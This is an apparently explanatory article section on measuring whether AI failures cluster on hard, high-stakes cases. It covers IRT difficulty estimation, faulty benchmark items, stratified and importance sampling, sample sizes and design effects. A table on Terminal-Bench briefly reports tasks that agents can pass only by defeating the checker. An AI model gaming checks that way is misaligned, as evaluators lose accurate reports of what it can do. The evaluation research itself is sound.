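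When each model's ability is estimated as a separate unknown, every added model adds another unknown. Paquin and Jain explain that the item estimates may then never converge on the true values, however many models take the test. Most current methods avoid this by assuming a distribution of abilities. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over that distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameter values, which is thorough but slow. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used it in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* on results from 102 models. Variational inference is a faster approximation, which Paquin and Jain used on about 14 million answers from 1,000 models. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, a 2025 analysis of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, estimates the parameters with a neural network.

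No method can estimate difficulty well for an item that every model fails. Raising the estimate always improves the fit, so the best-fitting value is infinite. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and found 27 problems that no run had solved. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which applies these models to safety tests, describes a similar failure for discrimination. If an item perfectly divides the models into strong ones that pass and weak ones that fail, a steeper curve always fits better. The usual solution is a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. This keeps the estimates finite, but the estimated difficulty of an unsolved item then depends partly on the evaluator's choice of prior.

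Items with almost no discrimination are just as troublesome. If strong and weak models are equally likely to pass an item, no point on the ability scale marks its difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions. A two-parameter model can't give a meaningful difficulty for these questions, but the share of models that fail them is still usable.

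### How many models are enough

Educational testing companies often have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions. AI evaluators usually have many questions but few models, and those models may form clusters of similar ability. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined whether IRT still works under these conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and used them to simulate tables of answers under three common IRT models. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four kinds of estimator recovered them: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

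Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they found that the classical estimators could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle large benchmarks, but they could give unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). According to Bulut's summary of their advice on sample size, 30 models are too few to recover item parameters well, and evaluators should check their own case by simulation. To do this, an evaluator treats the fitted abilities and difficulties as the truth, generates artificial answers from them, fits the statistical model again and compares the new estimates with the original ones.

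A rough calculation shows why 30 models are too few. In the one-parameter model, an answer is most informative about an item's difficulty when the AI model has a 50% chance of getting the item right. Even if all 30 models had that chance, the standard error of the difficulty estimate (the typical size of its random error) would be 1 / √(30 × 0.25), or about 0.37. The evaluator could then reliably tell which of two items was harder only if their difficulties differed by about 1, which is a large gap if the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

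Halving the error in a difficulty estimate takes four times as many models. Takayama and Shimizu found the same square-root pattern in simulations with up to 1,000 test-takers. They also warn that repeated runs of one model don't count as additional test-takers. Repeated runs show more precisely how that model performs, but not how hard the items are for models in general.

Recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of just right or wrong, can help estimate how hard each item is. In one simulation that started with 100 models scored only as right or wrong, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without them. The simulation assumed that the probabilities contain little noise. Some developers don't publish these probabilities, and they may not be available at all for models that reason at length before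 answering.

Unevenly spread abilities can also make it hard to tell which items are harder. Suppose that ten models have an ability of −2, ten have an ability of 2, and none fall in between. Two items with a discrimination of 3 and difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5 will produce nearly identical results, because the weak models fail both and the strong models pass both. The evaluator needs models of intermediate ability, since adding more models to the same two groups would barely help.

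Some evidence is more encouraging. Bulut simulated leaderboards of about 27 or 54 coding agents, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But the conditions were favourable, because the simulated abilities were normally distributed and the answers came from the same simple type of model that Bulut then fitted. Lin and colleagues compared scores from different halves of their 17 models and estimated the reliability of their difficulty ranking at 0.90. With 1,000 models, Paquin and Jain found that the difficulties from two random halves correlated at 0.992.

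Close agreement between difficulty estimates from two random halves of the models shows that the estimates are precise for that population, but not that they apply to other models. The 1,000 models in the second study included only 869 distinct ones, built from 50 combinations of model family and size, so both halves contained closely related models. With a few dozen models, sorting items into two or three difficulty bands is safer than relying on exact scores.

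A simpler check, before fitting anything, is whether models agree on which items are hard. Sun and colleagues ranked items by how many models solved them, then counted how often a model solved the harder item of a pair but not the easier one. They set a limit of 30% for these reversals. If there are many more, a single difficulty score won't describe any of the models well.

### The circularity problem

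Suppose five models each fail 20% of 1,000 items at random. To test whether the first model's failures cluster on hard items, an evaluator labels an item hard if at least two of the five models failed it. About 263 items get this label by chance. The first model failed about 45% of them but only 11% of the rest, even though no item is harder than any other.

This clustering comes entirely from the method. The evaluator used the first model's failures to help decide which items counted as hard, so those failures were bound to be more common on the hard items. If the evaluator scores difficulty from only the other four models, the first model's failure rate is 20% on both hard and easy items.

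The bands in *FinExam-10K* show the same effect on real data. A question is hard if the models' weighted success rate on it is at most one third, so their average score on the hard questions can't exceed 33.3%, whatever the questions are about. The best score was 85.3% overall and 34.7% on the hard questions. The definition guarantees a large fall for the average model, so this gap alone doesn't show that performance collapses on hard questions.

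When Lin and colleagues report one model's results by difficulty, they deal with this by recalculating the bands from the other 16 models. Leaving out any one model hardly changed their ranking of the questions (the lowest correlation was 0.983). The correction matters most when the panel is small, because each model then has more influence.

When a model is left out, its close relatives should be left out too. Two versions of the same model may share training data and make the same mistakes, so the older version's failures can predict many of the newer one's. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) leaves out the tested model's whole family, and Hofmann and colleagues removed the tested models and related ones before fitting. An evaluator testing a new release should likewise leave out earlier releases from that developer.

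Even with these precautions, if difficulty is measured by other models' failures, a finding that failures rise with difficulty shows only that the tested model tends to fail the same items as the other models. This is a real result, because it could have been false. But it doesn't show that the model fails on items that a doctor or a programmer would consider hard, which would require a measure of difficulty based on people.

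### Difficulty for people and for models

The best measure of human difficulty is the share of qualified people who fail an item, but collecting enough attempts is expensive. Expert ratings are cheaper but may be poor, as NIST's results on science questions suggest. Evaluators can also time how long skilled people take, which suits long tasks such as repairing software. These measures avoid circularity because none of them depends on what the tested model got wrong.

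Completion time is an imperfect measure of difficulty because a task can be long without any part of it being hard. Someone who gets each simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. If failures rise with completion time, the system may be unable to handle difficult steps, or it may just have more chances to slip on longer tasks. Times taken only from people who succeeded also leave out those who gave up, which makes the hardest tasks look easier than they are.

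Human judgments of difficulty often don't match how hard questions are for AI models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted one-parameter statistical models to published results on six datasets, each covering between 4,354 and 5,870 AI models. They compared the resulting difficulty estimates with properties people often use to judge difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps, and question and answer length.

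Most of the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 on the same problems but 0.49 on simpler word problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, longer answers tended to go with easier questions (−0.28). The model-based difficulties did carry over to newer models. When Kordi and colleagues tested a later model family that was not used in the fitting, its accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

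They conclude that what is hard for models differs from what people consider hard. The evidence for this is weaker than the low correlations suggest, because several of the measures are poor guides to human difficulty too. More people may fail a short riddle than a long calculation, and a question's grade level shows when pupils learn the topic, not how many get the question wrong. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found only a weak association between the stage of a finance exam and difficulty for models (0.174 on a scale from 0 to 1), but later stages don't consist only of harder questions.

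Actual human results give a better comparison. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) uses data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle of the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from a few letters. The correlation between how hard a word was for people and how often a model missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. A positive but far from perfect correlation may well be typical, though this is only one kind of puzzle, and an unusual one for language models, which process text in chunks instead of letters.

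Asking a model to estimate how hard a question is for people is a poor substitute for testing people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the student data, so averaging several of them would preserve much of the error.

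A system's failures may cluster on hard items when difficulty is measured by models' results, but be spread evenly across easy and hard items when it is measured by people's results. People's results are more useful for planning supervision. If a hospital asks doctors to double-check only the cases they find difficult, and the system fails just as often on the others, most of its errors could go unchecked. Other models' results are probably a better guide for predicting which items a new model will fail.

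### Annotating what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate what an item requires of whoever attempts it. They object that IRT estimates depend strongly on which systems are tested, so the scale shifts as new models replace old ones. They use 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

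Eleven of the 18 rubrics describe capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, so that ten simple sums don't count as difficult arithmetic. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess. Each level has a description and three example items, so that a person or a language model can apply it. For example, an item might be a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, followed by a question about where Sally will look. The item might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

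A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items and estimated the level each could handle on every scale. Comparing a model's levels with an item's gives a prediction of whether the model will succeed. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only reached level 2. Predictions based on the demand levels were more accurate than those from standard text-based predictors, especially on new tasks.

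These ratings are especially useful for studying clustering because they don't come from anyone's failures. They also give clues to why a system fails. But the evaluator has to decide how to combine the 18 ratings into a single difficulty score. Taking the highest is simple but crude. Training a predictor on test results is likely to be more accurate, but it brings the circularity back if those results include the tested system's failures on the same items, so the evaluator should train it on other systems' results.

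Raters may also miss what makes an item hard. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions from their text. Nine measures of structure, such as the depth of the reasoning and the rarity of the words, explained about 3% of the variation in difficulty. A small language model given the whole question, including the answer options, explained 13%, no more than the question's subject alone did. One small model seems too little evidence for their conclusion that this is close to the most any method could recover from the text. A larger model with detailed rubrics may do better, but evaluators should still check demand ratings against the failure rates of other systems before treating them as measures of difficulty.

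### False hardness

A measured failure rate can be high for reasons unrelated to ability. The answer key may be wrong, the question may leave out something essential, or the testing software may crash. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the records of 28,801 trials across 639 tasks from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents.

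No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues applied a series of checks to each of these and assigned it to the first category that fitted:

| Category | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | The author's own reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure-limited | Technical faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploit | There is firm evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the checker | 4 |
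| Certified-unsolved candidate | The reference solution passed every time anyone ran it | 78 |
| Uncertain solvability | None of the above | 21 |

All 125 tasks look equally hard on a leaderboard. Agents failed one of the certified tasks 33 times, typically after writing hundreds of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce). All 18 attempts at one of the infrastructure-limited tasks ended in a technical fault before the agent had done any real work.

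At least 26 of the 125 tasks, or 21%, had an identifiable fault. The true share could be higher, because some of the 21 uncertain tasks may be impossible. A certified task's working reference solution shows that the checker accepts one correct answer, but the checker may still reject others. The records contain only one run of the reference solution for 53 of the 78 certified tasks, so requiring at least two successful runs would leave 25 certified tasks.

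Some questions in *FinExam-10K* are missing a table or case description that originally came with them. These incomplete questions make up a quarter of the whole benchmark but 74% of the hard questions (1,065 of 1,437). Of the 188 questions that all 17 models failed, only 47 had all the information needed to answer them. The best score on hard questions rises from 34.7% to 54.6% when only complete questions count. Lin and colleagues report results separately for the complete questions and base their claims about reasoning mainly on those.

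Faulty items can create clustering where there is none. Estimating difficulty without the tested model's results doesn't help, because every other model fails those items too. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them impossible, and a system fails a random 10% of the sound ones. Based on other models' results, 100 items are rated hard, including all 50 impossible ones. The system fails those 50 and about five of the other 50 hard items, so its failure rate is 55% on hard items and 10% on the rest, entirely because of the faulty items.

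Errors in the records have the same effect. In one of the SWE-bench Verified runs that Bulut examined, the published score was 69.6%, but the detailed file marked every task as failed. Bulut dropped that run and one other. Keeping them would have made many tasks look harder than they were.

IRT can reveal some faulty items, but not those that every model fails. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. A wrong key marks a strong model's correct answer as a failure, so success on the item stops rising with ability. But when every model fails an item, the results contain no information about its discrimination and can't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. That takes other evidence, such as a working solution or a careful reading by an expert. Reviewers' time is best spent on the items that nearly all systems fail, because faults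 are likely to be concentrated there.

For tasks that at least one agent has passed, effort gives a finer measure of difficulty than the pass rate. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recorded the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a first success. Tasks from a broader group of genuinely hard candidates needed more tokens than more tractable tasks in about 75% of comparisons. The token count is useful but far from decisive, since a long task may need many tokens without being hard.

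An evaluator who can't check every suspicious item can calculate the association between failure and difficulty twice, once with all the items and once without those that every system failed. The second calculation also leaves out sound items that are too hard for current systems, so its result isn't necessarily more accurate. But if the association is similar in both, faulty items that every system failed can't be its main cause.

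## Choosing the cases and how many are needed

Running the system on a random sample of items scored for stakes and difficulty works well for estimating the average error rate but badly for measuring clustering, because cases that are both hard and high-stakes are usually rare. If 20% of cases are hard, 10% are high-stakes and the two are unrelated, only 2% are both, so a random sample of 500 would contain about ten of them. A system that fails 20% of such cases would fail about two in the sample, and in 13% of samples it would fail none.

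### Crossing difficulty with stakes

A crossed design avoids this by sorting the items on both scores and then sampling each combination separately. With two levels of each score there are four cells. In this hypothetical example, the evaluator can afford 1,200 cases and takes 300 from each cell:

| Cell | Share of actual use | Cases in a random sample | Cases in the crossed sample | Failures in the crossed sample |
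|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, low-stakes | 72% | 864 | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Hard, low-stakes | 18% | 216 | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Easy, high-stakes | 8% | 96 | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Hard, high-stakes | 2% | 24 | 300 | 60 (20%) |

Here, high stakes make no difference to the failure rate among easy cases but double it among hard ones. A random sample could easily miss this because it has only 24 hard, high-stakes cases. The standard error of their failure rate is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points in the crossed sample.

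Crossing difficulty with stakes also helps when the two are correlated. If nearly all high-stakes cases are hard, a random sample contains few easy high-stakes cases, and the evaluator can't tell whether difficulty or stakes accounts for the failures. Deliberately adding more easy high-stakes cases lets the evaluator separate the two effects.

### Reweighting to the deployment mix

The system failed 102 of the 1,200 crossed cases, or 8.5%. This isn't an estimate of its failure rate in actual use, because a quarter of the sample is hard and high-stakes, compared with 2% of real cases. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies the failure rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of actual use and adds up the results:

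**failure rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ**

Here p is the failure rate in a stratum, w is the stratum's share of the deployment mix, and the shares add up to 1. In the example, the overall failure rate is 0.72 × 2% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% = 3.8%.

The formula also works for success rates. The system in the earlier IRT example succeeded on 98.9% of items with a difficulty of −1 and 18.2% of items with a difficulty of 3. If 10% of cases are of the hard kind, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 18.2% = 90.8%. If 40% are hard, the rate drops to 66.6%, although the system is the same. The shares should come from records of what people use the system for. An evaluator without such records can publish the rate in each stratum instead.

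Oversampling rare cases makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. In the example, the standard error of the 3.8% estimate is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for a random sample of the same size. That loss seems worth accepting because oversampling makes the estimate for the most important cell more than three times as precise.

Equal cells are a sensible default but not the best choice for every purpose. If the aim is to estimate expected loss, a standard rule from survey statistics is to allocate cases in proportion to w × s × √(p(1 − p)), where s is the stakes in the stratum. With stakes of 50 and 1, about 600 of the 1,200 cases should be easy and high-stakes, 430 hard and high-stakes, and only 170 low-stakes. The easy high-stakes cell gets the most because it is four times as common as the hard high-stakes cell. The rule requires the failure rates that the evaluator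 is trying to measure, but a small pilot can supply rough values. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes an adaptive method that gives more samples to strata as they show higher failure rates and greater uncertainty.

Evaluators can also give each item its own chance of selection. In importance sampling, they choose failure-prone items more often and then count each failure by

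weight = probability of the item in actual use / probability of the item in the test

If an item is five times as likely to appear in the test as in actual use, failing it counts as a fifth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as every item the system might fail has some chance of being selected.

When failures are rare, sampling the likely failures more often can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million random runs. They took templates of grade school maths problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers, and tested three small models. They used a limited number of runs to learn which values tended to cause failures, then sampled those values more often. In the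 best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

This worked so well because the failures were very concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, were on problems containing the fraction 2/7. That fraction doesn't look especially hard, and the stakes are the same as for any other. So failures can be concentrated in cases that an evaluator wouldn't normally score as harder or higher-stakes.

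Importance sampling depends on a good guess about where the failures are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that importance sampling is efficient when failures are rare and the scores that predict them are reliable, while stratified sampling works better when the scores are poor. The paper therefore combines the two by using importance sampling within strata. Kim and colleagues protect against bad guesses by drawing part of the sample from the original distribution.

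### How many cases each cell needs

If a system's true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Three hundred cases without a failure therefore show that the rate is probably below 1%. Kaur (2026) calculates the exact minimum as 299 cases in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an analysis of tests designed to provoke harmful outputs.

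These 300 cases all have to come from the cell being measured. If hard, high-stakes cases are 2% of the total, a random sample would need about 15,000 cases to include 300 of them. If an evaluator spreads 300 cases evenly over four cells and sees no failures, the upper bound on each cell's failure rate is 3/75, or 4%, rather than 1%.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3%, well below the 1% limit, has only a 41% chance of passing 300 cases without a failure. One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1% would take about 475 cases. With 1,000 cases, a system could fail up to four and still meet the limit, and a system with a true rate of 0.3% would do so 82% of the time. The evaluator should choose the number of cases before running the test, because adding cases until the bound falls below the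 limit makes the bound unreliable.

Comparing failure rates between cells can take more cases than putting a limit on the rate in one cell. An evaluator needs about 200 cases in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 2% and 4%, the number rises to about 1,140 per cell. A test large enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate in a system that fails often may therefore be too small to detect a doubling in one that rarely fails.

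Kaur also shows that the value of a clean result depends on how rare the failures are. If the question is whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts without harm is strong evidence for the lower rate, under which it is about 14 times as likely. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same run is weak evidence, because it is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A single harmful output would be stronger evidence than the clean run when comparing these two rates, but weaker when comparing the higher two. For very rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply, because adding prompts alone would take an impractical number.

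### Variants of one case

All these calculations assume the cases are independent. Many tests instead take a small number of cases and make several versions of each, for example by changing a patient's age or sex. NOHARM's 1,100 clinical tasks come from 100 cases with 11 versions each, and a test of triage advice from ChatGPT Health also used repeated variants. If a system misinterprets a case, it may well fail most of the versions, so the later versions add less information than new cases would.

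Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between results on two versions of the same case, and σ² the variance of a single result. The sum of m results has a variance of mσ² from the results themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For independent results it would be σ²/m, so the remaining factor is the cost of the correlation. Statisticians call it the design effect:

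**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, a test like NOHARM has a design effect of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, so its 1,100 tasks give about as much information as 183 independent ones. If a model failed none of the 1,100 tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.6%, compared with 0.27% if the tasks were independent. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is 550.

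Adding more versions of each case soon stops helping. With 100 cases and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.5, or 200, however many versions there are. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system fails hard, high-stakes cases should therefore spend the budget on new cases.

Variants are much better for testing whether a particular detail matters. For example, an evaluator can check whether a patient's sex changes the advice by comparing two versions of the same case. The correlation between the versions is then an advantage, because whatever makes the case easy or hard affects both and largely cancels out.

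### Differences within a cell

Reweighting corrects the proportions of the cells, but it assumes that the cases in each cell resemble those in actual use. That assumption can be wrong. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that studies of a diagnostic test can misrepresent how it performs in practice if they include too narrow a range of patients, a problem that became known as spectrum bias.

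*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the spectrum effect arises. Many diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests make most of their errors on patients near the cut-off. A study that compares very ill people with healthy ones leaves out most of these patients.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The first study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the uninfected. In a second study, of the general population, the same test detects 72% of infections and correctly clears 92% of the uninfected.

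A doctor might adjust the first study's results to a practice where 10% of patients with symptoms are infected. This gives a 78% chance that a patient with a positive result is infected, but the second study's figures give a 50% chance. Adjusting the share of infected patients wasn't enough, because the infected patients differed between the two studies.

The size of the problem varies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how accurate the test was. A similar problem could affect an AI benchmark if its hard, high-stakes items are textbook emergencies while real patients describe vague symptoms. Adding more textbook cases would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

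*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem. Hidden stratification means that a category contains unlabelled subgroups, and a system may do much worse on some of them. The paper's best-known example is a system that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, was 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one.

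The system did worst on patients without a chest drain. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so these patients were untreated and in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, which kept the average high. The failures clearly clustered on high-stakes cases, though the system predates today's general-purpose models.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups:

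- An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases. This showed that a hip fracture system with an overall detection rate of 98.1% found only 90.0% of subtle fractures, although there were just 38 of them.
- An expert can look through the system's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains.
- An algorithm can group similar images and compare error rates between the groups. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the groups hardly differed in the features of interest.

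Labelling cases in advance only identifies subgroups that the expert thinks of. Looking through errors can reveal others, but some patterns will appear by chance, so an evaluator should check that the patterns hold on new cases.

Poor performance on a subgroup isn't always dangerous. On the bone and joint X-rays, the system did poorly on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76), which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought unlikely to matter much clinically. Evaluators therefore have to check each time whether hidden failures fall on high-stakes cases. Hidden failures also remain a problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging often don't match the information developers have about each image, such as where it was taken.

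### Items kept because models failed them

Some benchmark builders keep only items that current models get wrong, which can make a system look far worse than it is on ordinary cases. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides an unusually direct measurement of this effect. In its benchmark, models judge whether sentences in 30 languages contain a grammatical error. Professional linguists wrote sentences to trick language models, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five models. Burkert and colleagues then kept 100 valid sentences per language, mainly the hardest.

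They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for chance and negative for answers worse than chance. They also ran five model configurations on 541 valid sentences that hadn't made it into the benchmark:

| Configuration | Selected sentences | Unselected sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
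| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.4 does fairly well on the sentences that weren't selected for the benchmark, so a reader who saw only the benchmark might conclude that it can't judge grammar at all. But for the comparison, Burkert and colleagues used only unselected sentences that had fooled at most one panel model. This favors easy sentences, though the linguists had written every sentence in both groups as a trap. The comparison shows that selection has a very large effect, but it doesn't give the error rate on everyday text.

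Selection also affects some models more than others. Burkert and colleagues rescored the models on sentences that would have qualified without a given developer's panel member. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. The xAI models in the ranking weren't on the panel, so their disadvantage came from another xAI model that was. Google's and OpenAI's models hardly changed.

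The main danger in measuring clustering is selecting items differently in different cells. If a team keeps only the medical questions that models failed but takes trivia questions as they come, failure rates will rise with stakes because of how the team built the test. Reweighting can't fix this if the filter removed all the easy medical questions, because there are no results for those questions to reweight. An evaluator should use the same selection rule in every cell or, better, select on scores that don't depend on any model's answers. In either case, the evaluator should also keep a random sample of the rejected items for comparison.

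Filtering out items that a model gets right for the wrong reasons can cause a similar problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter that removes legal multiple-choice questions a model can answer from the options alone. One model saw only the options for about 12,000 questions and tried each question eight times, with the options in a different order each time. The filter kept the 8,128 questions that the model got right no more than four times. On these, the model scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter had removed questions whose options led it to the right answer but kept those whose options led it to a wrong one. The paper's title suggests that other models may still be able to guess the answers in such a set.

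### Uneven coverage of the items

Even a well-chosen set of items can give misleading results if different systems answer different parts of it. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, describes two systems that both succeed 73% of the time. One has an ability of 2 and was tested only on items with a difficulty of 1, while the other has an ability of −0.5 and was tested only on items with a difficulty of −1.5. Their averages are equal because each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items.

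Kang then simulated ten systems and ten items under 150 combinations of missing results and spread of difficulty. Ranking by averages worked well when every system took every item. In the worst case, with 70% of results missing and the gaps depending on difficulty, the correlation between the ranking by averages and the true ranking fell to 0.24. When the gaps were random, it never fell below 0.77. For rankings from an IRT model, the correlation was always at least 0.993, but Kang had generated the data from the same kind of model, and real results would probably fit that model less well.

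IRT also needs enough overlap in items to link the systems. In Kang's simulations, each system took at least two items and at least three systems took each item. If one group of systems took only easy items and another took only hard ones, we couldn't tell whether the second group's lower scores came from weaker systems or harder items. Running every system on the same crossed sample avoids this problem. If that costs too much, a shared set of items from every cell can link the systems.

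Gaps can also appear within a single system's results. If long tasks time out and the evaluator drops them, most of the missing results will be from hard cases, and the failure rate for those cases will look too low. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether a timeout counts as a failure and report the number of timeouts in each cell.

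## Testing whether failure rises with difficulty and stakes

Once every item has a stakes score, a difficulty score and a result, the simplest analysis is a table of failure rates. These are the rates from the crossed sample of 1,200 cases, with 95% intervals:

| Difficulty | Low stakes | High stakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% (0.9% to 4.3%) | 2% (0.9% to 4.3%) | 0 points (−2.5 to +2.5) |
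| Hard | 10% (7.1% to 13.9%) | 20% (15.9% to 24.9%) | 10 points (4.3 to 15.7) |

The four rates have Wilson intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends these for pass-or-fail results, based on simulated tests with 15 to 100 items. The textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in small cells. For one failure in 40 cases, it runs from −2.3% to 7.3%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 12.9%.

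The last column compares the rates directly because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Among hard cases, the high-stakes ones fail more often, by between 4 and 16 percentage points. Among easy cases, the observed difference is zero, but the data would also fit a rise from 2% to 4.5% at high stakes, so the failure rate could double there too.

If a language model judges which answers are failures, its mistakes can make failure appear to rise with stakes when it doesn't. Suppose a system fails 10% of cases at both low and high stakes, and the judge catches every failure but also rejects 2% of the good low-stakes answers and 6% of the good high-stakes ones. The measured failure rates are then 11.8% and 15.4%. Arawjo found that for pass-or-fail scores, closer agreement between the judge and people made false findings less common but didn't eliminate them. Arawjo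 recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random subset of the answers, and the average gap between their scores and the judge's is used to correct the judge's average over all the answers. To test for clustering, an evaluator needs human labels for every combination of difficulty and stakes, since the judge's bias may differ between them.

### The severity tilt

The severity tilt condenses the relationship between failure and stakes into one number. The stakes-weighted error rate is E[FS] / E[S]. Subtracting the plain error rate and putting both terms over E[S] gives

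**severity tilt = E[FS] / E[S] − E[F] = (E[FS] − E[F]E[S]) / E[S] = Cov(F, S) / E[S]**

In the 900/100 example, the tilt was 13.5 percentage points (17.3% − 3.8%).

The system in the crossed sample also has a plain error rate of 3.8% in actual use. With the same stakes values of 50 and 1, its weighted error rate is 5.3%, so its tilt is 1.5 points. The two systems fail equally often, but about 20 of every 38 failures are on critical cases for the first system, compared with about 6 of every 38 for the second. The 1.5-point tilt is calculated from error rates reweighted to match the deployment mix. The raw sample, in which half the cases are high-stakes, would give a tilt of 2.4 points.

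The stakes scale limits how large the tilt can be. The tilt is largest when every failure is on an item with the highest weight, and the weighted error rate is then the plain rate times the ratio of the highest weight to the mean weight. In the 900/100 example that ratio is 50 / 5.9, or about 8.5. On a narrow scale it can be barely above 1.

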